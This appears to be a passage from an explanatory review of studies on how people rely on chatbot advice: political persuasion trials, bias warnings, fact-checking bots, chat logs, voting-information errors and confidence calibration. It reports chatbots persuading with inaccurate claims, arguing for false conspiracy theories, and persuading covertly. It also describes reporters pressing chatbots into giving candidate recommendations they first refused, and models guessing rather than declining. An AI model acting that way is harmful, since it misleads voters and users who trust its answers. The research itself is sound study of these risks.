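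Politics has a larger effect when the advice itself is political. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 1,776 people read about a researcher who had written a book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience or an engineering degree and little experience. Sharing the participant's view raised trust in the researcher more than twice as much as having the better credentials. Participants trusted an engineer who agreed with them (5.05 on average) more than a medical researcher who disagreed (4.01).

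This preference is easier to defend than the one in the shape task. As Elga's case of Ann and Beth suggests, someone who thinks a view on abortion is mistaken has some reason to doubt the judgment of people who hold it. But participants also thought that the researcher who agreed with them had studied the subject longer, even though agreement is not evidence of longer study.

### What a persuasion trial measures

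Most experiments on chatbots and politics are persuasion trials. The researchers choose a position and instruct the chatbot to persuade participants of it, whereas a judge-advisor experiment only shows participants an answer. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to the chatbot, and rate it again. The researchers then compare these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

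These trials can't measure weight of advice, because the chatbot doesn't recommend a number. A participant who goes from 40 to 50 has moved 10 points towards the chatbot's side, but the chatbot didn't advise them to go to 100, so we can't say they took a sixth of its advice.

The 10 points alone can't show overreliance either. Someone who has just learned several true and relevant facts about rent control should perhaps move that far. But if the researchers choose the chatbot's side by coin toss, its conclusion is no evidence of which side is right. A listener who knew this would respond only to the evidence the chatbot presented, and would keep in mind that it had probably left out evidence for the other side.

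Researchers therefore need an outside standard to judge whether a chatbot has changed people's attitudes too much. They can check whether the chatbot's claims were true, or compare how far people move towards true and false conclusions.

### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion trials. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model without extra training, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by about 12 points. More than a third of that effect remained a month later. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

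The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies, which included telling stories and appealing to the user's moral values. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by their developers. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They randomised instructions and training rather than the number of claims itself, and these changed other things too, so the extra claims may not account for all of the added persuasion.

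The changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 6. Of those claims, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

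False claims do not seem especially persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded people no better. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. Still, a user who treats a large number of facts as a sign of a strong case will tend to give a chatbot the most weight when its claims are least reliable. Steyvers's participants made a similar mistake with long explanations.

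### Chatbots against expert persuaders

If the number of claims matters so much, a chatbot should be more persuasive than people, who type more slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

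| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

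The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. Without these limits, the AI produced 294 words almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The limits also reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The number of claims could account for nearly the whole gap. It explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the 13 groups in the first two studies. In an analysis of individual conversations that adjusted for the number of claims, AI and people differed by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. But the limits on the AI reduced the length and speed of its replies along with the number of claims. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections, so a slower chatbot might persuade less even if it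 made as many claims.

Most of the effect faded within five to ten months. Among people the researchers contacted again after that time, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. Maier's chatbot had no detectable effect on donations, but nobody had instructed it to raise money, and the sum at stake was much larger, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

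### True and false claims

Participants in these conversations showed little sign of spotting false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Conspiracy theories provide a stricter test, because most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects in both directions.

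This is clear evidence of overreliance, because people who could tell good evidence from bad should have moved much further towards the truth than away from it. Participants could tell the difference to some extent. Of those who heard the case against a theory from the version without safeguards, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. An instruction to the model helped more. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.

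### Telling people that ChatGPT is against their party

People become harder to persuade when they think the chatbot favors the other political side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic belief with a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers chose six beliefs they considered misconceptions, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one less for a citizen. Every participant held at least one of them.

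Participants rated how strongly they agreed with the belief, from 0 to 4. The model then had three replies in which to bring them round to the consensus view of academic economists, with instructions to stay truthful. Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems may have biases despite efforts to correct them.
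- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's views, which might bias its answers.
- The last group read the same warning, along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They also saw a photograph of Altman with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the other party.

| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement, on the 0–4 scale | Reduction in persuasion |
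|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| General note about bias | No significant difference from the blank screen | – |
| Warning of slant against their party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

In the control group, 34% of participants abandoned their belief completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. The warning worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, and strength of party loyalty made no significant difference. The warning also slightly reduced people's trust in chatbots generally and their willingness to let AI challenge their views again.

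People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, and were not noticeably more dismissive. The researchers had expected that people might pay less attention to a source they thought was biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this result as partisans defending their side. Careful people could also respond this way to a source they have reason to doubt, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from the transcripts.

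### When is the discount warranted?

A warning about slant justifies discounting advice only if the warning is true of that advice. Here, Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, but both talked to the same model with the same instructions. Altman's donations and the photographs were real, and the training data presumably includes material from both sides. But the model can't lean both left and right overall, so at least one party received a misleading warning. If American studies that find a left-wing slant are correct, the warning given to Democrats was misleading.

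The direction of a chatbot's slant should also affect how much people discount its advice. A Republican who thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves has reason to discount a left-leaning chatbot that denies it. But a Republican who supports rent control should give more weight to the same chatbot's argument against rent control, because that argument goes against the chatbot's supposed leaning. The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the person's belief matched their party's usual position. Participants therefore seem to have discounted everything the chatbot told them, without considering which way its slant would push a particular answer.

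The right size for the discount is harder to determine. In the minimum-wage example, cutting the weight of the advice by 28%, from 0.8 to 0.58, would be right if the advice had a slant of about 2.8 percentage points that the user couldn't correct for. The warnings didn't include the size of any slant. They were also about the chatbot's own leanings, but its task was to argue for the consensus among economists, which anyone can look up. Discounting the chatbot's account of that consensus because of Altman's donations looks like underreliance. The case for calling it underreliance is weaker for the belief that the government should balance its budget like a household, because that is partly a question of values.

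A different warning had a larger effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The warning reduced attitude change by 48%, though the absolute reduction was modest, at about 2 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

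This warning resembles the general note about bias that had no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. The results may differ because the note described a flaw that AI companies try to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's warning described a possible intention to persuade. Their warning was also accurate, since the chatbot was instructed to argue one side, so it was reasonable for people to give its arguments much less weight. Nobody yet knows whether the same warning would make people give less weight to a chatbot designed to be balanced.

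### Fact-checkers from the left and the right

People already ask chatbots on social media whether news stories are true, and a company could configure such a chatbot to suit its own politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether people would listen to a fact-checking chatbot configured with political views opposed to their own.

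The researchers built two chatbots from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers instructed each bot to reflect its side's principles. Both also cited independent fact-checkers where possible. Participants saw examples of the outlets each bot used, but the introduction did not call either bot liberal or conservative.

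The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They asked a bot at least one question about each headline, then rated the headline again. The bot's first reply always began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. In the first study, 412 people used each of two bots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight.

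| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People were harder to mislead about false headlines, perhaps because some were implausible or familiar. An inconclusive verdict usually lowered trust, although its effect on true headlines changed direction between the studies. It is reasonable to trust a headline somewhat less after such a verdict, because a bot that searches the news should normally find reports of a real event.

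Following a wrong verdict counts as overreliance in that case, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to follow the bots in general. Between 80% and 91% of the verdicts were correct, depending on the bot and the study, so people who ignored them would usually be worse informed. To do better, participants needed a way to tell which verdicts were wrong, but right and wrong verdicts came in the same format, with an explanation and sources.

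The bots' politics made little difference to whether people believed them. In the first study, true headlines that were unfavourable to a participant's side gained less trust when the bot seemed politically distant than when it seemed moderate. This pattern did not appear for false headlines. In the second study, politics had a much clearer effect on which bot people chose, with 89% of liberals picking the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one.

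This seems to conflict with the effect of the party warnings, but those warnings told people outright that ChatGPT might be biased against their side. The two fact-checkers also drew on some of the same independent sites and were both usually right, so people had less reason to distrust the opposing one. Participants were also asking for a check on a headline, not hearing an argument against a belief they had just stated. The study had no group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, so part of the change may come from rating them a second time.

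### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people talked about politics because researchers asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to discuss politics. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

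For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant that argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation, within a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

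The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of covert persuasion. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about 1 point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is partly because people rarely received the message. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page to create more openings. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 when Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never heard the assistant argue its side.

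The sentences that named basic income also totaled only about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to bring up basic income heard its arguments more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A few passing remarks may be less persuasive than one sustained argument, which would fit the evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying many claims.

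The effects probably faded as well. People in the open conversation gave their opinions right afterwards, while most covert messages had come days or weeks earlier. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week. These groups may also differ in other ways, because people chose what to talk about.

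In a separate experiment, one conversation about basic income with either of the models behind the assistant moved opinion by at least 0.56 standard deviations, so weak models don't explain the difference. Secrecy doesn't explain it either. Participants found the covert assistant slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were a little less willing to keep using it, but they rated the open persuader far more biased and were persuaded anyway.

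The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions secretly through occasional remarks. It is much weaker evidence that people give a chatbot's political advice little weight, because most participants received very little. Someone who asks a chatbot directly about the minimum wage will probably get a full answer.

### Too much weight or too little?

People give political advice from chatbots too much weight in some cases and too little in others. They clearly gave too much weight to false arguments for conspiracy theories. People who discounted an accurate account of what economists think because of a warning about partisan bias probably gave it too little. These trials can't show whether people gave too much or too little weight to advice on whether there should be a basic income, because the right answer depends partly on values. None of the trials tested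 advice about forecasts, which researchers could eventually have checked against outcomes.

Both errors can occur because users respond to what they can see, such as the number of facts in an answer or the politics of its source, and neither reliably indicates whether a particular answer is right.

The same user can make both errors in one conversation. Suppose a chatbot's answers on tax should get a weight of 0.8 and its answers on rent control should get 0.2. A user who can't tell the difference gives both 0.5, which is too little for tax and too much for rent control. A warning that cuts every weight by 28% lowers both to 0.36, which is closer to the right weight for rent control but further from it for tax. To correct both errors, the user needs a signal that differs between the two topics.

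## Records of real conversations and surveys of users

Researchers use chat logs and surveys to study how people use chatbots outside experiments, in which a researcher decides what people ask and when they must answer. A log contains what a user typed, but not what the user believed, looked up elsewhere or did afterwards. Researchers can ask about all of this in surveys, but people may misremember their habits or describe them too favourably.

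### Questioning answers in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often users question what a chatbot tells them. They used ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to take part. The ShareChat conversations came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They extracted 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message.

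A language model then sorted the messages. About three quarters responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, and the model classified each of these as checking, challenging or accepting. Suppose a chatbot writes that applications close on Friday, according to an agency's official notice. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking, which means asking for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer. A user who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging. A user who carries on without doing either is accepting.

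Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers, and challenges seem to have been slightly more common than checks. Right after accepting one answer, users challenged the next one 10.1% of the time and checked it 8.2% of the time.

The 28.7% figure excludes answers that got no reply, such as the last one in each conversation. Including one such answer for each of the 98,007 conversations lowers the share to about 23%. Some users who left without replying were presumably satisfied, while others may have given up or opened a search engine. "Accepting" is just as hard to interpret, because it includes people who verified the answer elsewhere before continuing.

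Users questioned answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that opened with a technical problem or a search for information were more than twice as likely to be in that tenth as those that opened with a writing task. Biswas and Lin did not separate out political conversations.

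They also tested which features of an answer were associated with users checking or challenging it. The table compares answers that had each feature with answers that lacked it, after adjusting for factors such as topic, length and model. The 1.10 for hedges means the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher when the answer contained a hedge. If users normally check 13 answers for every 100 they accept, they would check about 14 for every 100 when the answers contain a hedge.

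| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge or other sign of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Strong expression of certainty | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |
| Mention of research, reports or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

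The figures for web addresses come from a less detailed analysis, because few answers contained one. All of these results are correlations, so a link may prompt people to look more closely, or people who care about evidence may ask the kind of question that gets a link. The results also varied by task. In conversations about technical problems, hedges were associated with more checking (1.08) but less challenging (0.86).

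Chatbots often mentioned evidence without linking to it. Almost 32% of answers mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because about a third of the mentions the software detected were false alarms in a small audit, and the saved conversations may lack links that users saw on screen. Even so, users who want to know which studies a chatbot is referring to usually have to ask.

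A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the messages the model labelled as checking and 92% of those it labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages the model missed. Biswas and Lin also didn't assess whether the chatbots' answers were right, so the 28.7% measures how often people question chatbots, whether they are disputing a correct answer or catching an error.

### What people say about checking

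Most of the checking that people report would not appear in a chat log. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. About 95% said they verified answers sometimes but not always, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Their most common methods were looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot provided and seeing what other people online had said. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

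People's main reasons for checking were to confirm the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to confirm them before passing them on (52.2%). About 39% said they checked when the stakes were high.

These reports probably make people sound more careful than they are. On a five-point scale, respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that they often double-checked answers (3.41), but were close to neutral on whether they checked only answers that seemed obviously false (3.12). Checking only those answers works poorly with chatbots because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Yet 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy.

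Four fifths of respondents said they had received at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, although a third of those said it happened rarely. The remaining fifth may have received only accurate answers or missed the mistakes. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports a similar result from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

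Before the survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American users aged 16 to 29 about what a confidence label would mean to them. Their interpretations included the chance that an answer is right, the share of it that is accurate, and how much of it came from the source it cited. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

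The double-checking interpretation is the most worrying, because it would discourage people from checking the very answers that a model is confidently wrong about. Another participant used confidence as designers intend, to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Eight young people can't show how common each interpretation is, but their responses show that a percentage given without explanation can be interpreted in all these ways.

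The interviews also help explain why people who value sources don't always read them. One participant admitted that they probably skip sources when in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

### How many people ask about politics

Few Americans use chatbots for election information, though estimates vary with the wording of the question. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Of those adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

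A Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October found a much lower share, with 8% using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Pew asked what people were doing at the time, while AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 71% of those users used chatbots to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. One voter who had used a chatbot to pick candidates told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it felt easier than reading the newspaper, "but I am not sure that everything was correct".

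Republicans and Democrats seem to feel much the same about chatbots in general. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. With a sample this small, the differences could easily be chance. The question was also only about comfort with one use, so the two parties might still differ in how accurate they think chatbots are.

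### Wrong answers about voting

A registration deadline is not a contested question, so it is a good test of the harm that relying on unchecked chatbot answers can do. Before the November 2026 midterms, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

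If such errors were independent and evenly spread, someone who asked five questions and followed every answer would have a 26% chance of being misled at least once. But the error rate varied widely between chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them might have registered too late.

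Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, sometimes including a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to produce this response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in a week in September. This figure is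 compatible with the polls, because someone who asks for a recommendation once may have hundreds of conversations about other things.

Other tests found higher error rates but counted errors differently. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes another in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error.

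These tests measured only what chatbots wrote, so nobody knows how many voters acted on a wrong answer. Voters can check a deadline in a minute on their state's election website, but they may need the chatbot to point them there. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

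### Asking Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks

On the social network X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about subjects such as politics and economics. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a later version of the research, in which the count is 1,555,275. Some of these users tagged the bot to mock the person who wrote the post, not to get an answer.

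People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Similarly, most participants in the experiment with configured fact-checkers chose the bot closer to their own politics. Republicans and Democrats may therefore get their answers from different chatbots even when they feel much the same about chatbots in general.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In the first version of the study, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The later version used 188 posts, each rated by three fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

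On the later figures, Grok-3 did about as well as another human fact-checker would have. But the professionals disagreed with each other about four times in ten, so a verdict of "true" or "false" will often sound more certain than it should. Equal rates of agreement also don't rule out a slant, because the bot's disagreements could all go in one direction while the professionals' went in both.

In a separate experiment, Renault and colleagues found that reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which bot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. In an earlier experiment, a warning about ChatGPT's politics made people harder to persuade, and Grok's name alone may have a similar effect.

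### Do users check more than laboratory participants?

The logs and the laboratory studies measured different behavior, so their similar rates don't show that people question chatbots about as often in both settings. In the logs, users questioned 28.7% of the answers they replied to, but a user can object to an answer without checking it. In the laboratory, Kim's participants searched the web after 23% of unhedged answers and Villavicencio's after 34% of unmarked ones. The logs don't include searches outside the chat. The survey covers them, but not how many answers people checked.

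People probably check a smaller share of answers in everyday use than Kim's and Villavicencio's participants did. Those participants had more reason to check than people usually do, because they faced difficult medical questions and saw wrong answers half the time. Users at home could well check more on the few questions that matter most to them, since they have more time, can ask friends and may have a personal stake in the answer. However, the British adults who asked for personal advice were not noticeably more cautious when the consequences were serious, so high stakes don't guarantee more checking.

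Hedges also seem to prompt less checking in real conversations than in the laboratory. First-person hedges in Kim's experiment raised the odds that a participant would search the web by about 70%, whereas hedges in the logs went with a 10% higher ratio of checks to acceptances. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a hedge. Kim's hedges opened the answer, while Biswas and Lin counted a phrase such as "may be" anywhere in the text. By that definition, 62% of Grok's answers in the logs expressed uncertainty, and hedges that appear in most answers give users little help in deciding which ones to check.

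## Tests of the models: does stated confidence match accuracy?

Hedges, percentages and confidence labels can help users decide what to check only if they tend to signal less confidence when the model is wrong. Researchers test this by giving a model many questions with known answers, recording the confidence stated with each answer, and comparing it with whether the answer was correct.

### How researchers measure calibration

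A reliability diagram compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and plot the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as a single number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The first group has a gap of 10 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.05.

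The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It takes the stated confidence as a fraction, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result and averages over all answers. Lower is better. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says 90% can expect a score of

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

If it says 70% instead, its expected score is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Saying 50% every time also gives 0.25, so overstating its confidence by 20 points is as bad for this model's score as claiming to have no idea. In general, a model that is right with probability p and states confidence c has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

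Researchers usually measure discrimination as Steyvers and colleagues did, by how often confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. This statistic, called AUROC, counts ties as half, so confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares three models that each get 70 of 100 answers right.

| What the model says | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
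|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on fifty answers (45 right), 50% on the other fifty (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

ECE doesn't distinguish the last two models, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also reports AUROC.

### Guessing instead of declining

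AA-Omniscience, a simpler test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or declined. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. The test also has a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is 50 in this example. Declining leaves the net score unchanged and a wrong answer lowers it, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the test came out in November 2025,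 Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The table gives the firm's figures from October and November 2026; the GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

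| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. Those two figures imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong, so it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of just 8%, but a model that knows little can get a low rate by declining to answer almost everything.

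Someone reading a model's answer needs to know how often the model is right when it gives one. Fable 5.2 was right in 79 of the 91 answers it gave, or about 87%. A model that knew only half the answers but had a hallucination rate of 4% would give 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones out of 100 questions, so 96% of its answers would be right. Users could rely on its answers more, but would get no answer to almost half their questions.

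Hallucination rates from different sources are hard to compare. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower, and Fortune (2026) found that the company changed it from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. A different test or a different denominator can explain much of such a gap. A model that gets 96 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 2 has an error rate of 2% over all questions, but a hallucination rate of 50% over the 4 it didn't answer correctly.

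### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Declining to answer is a yes-or-no signal, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked ten models to state their confidence as a percentage. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, every model had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 it could have earned by saying 50% each time. The best score was 0.33, for GPT-5-nano. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50. The exam's creators kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which tends to make models look overconfident. The same models would look much better on easier questions, and stronger models have since replaced all ten.

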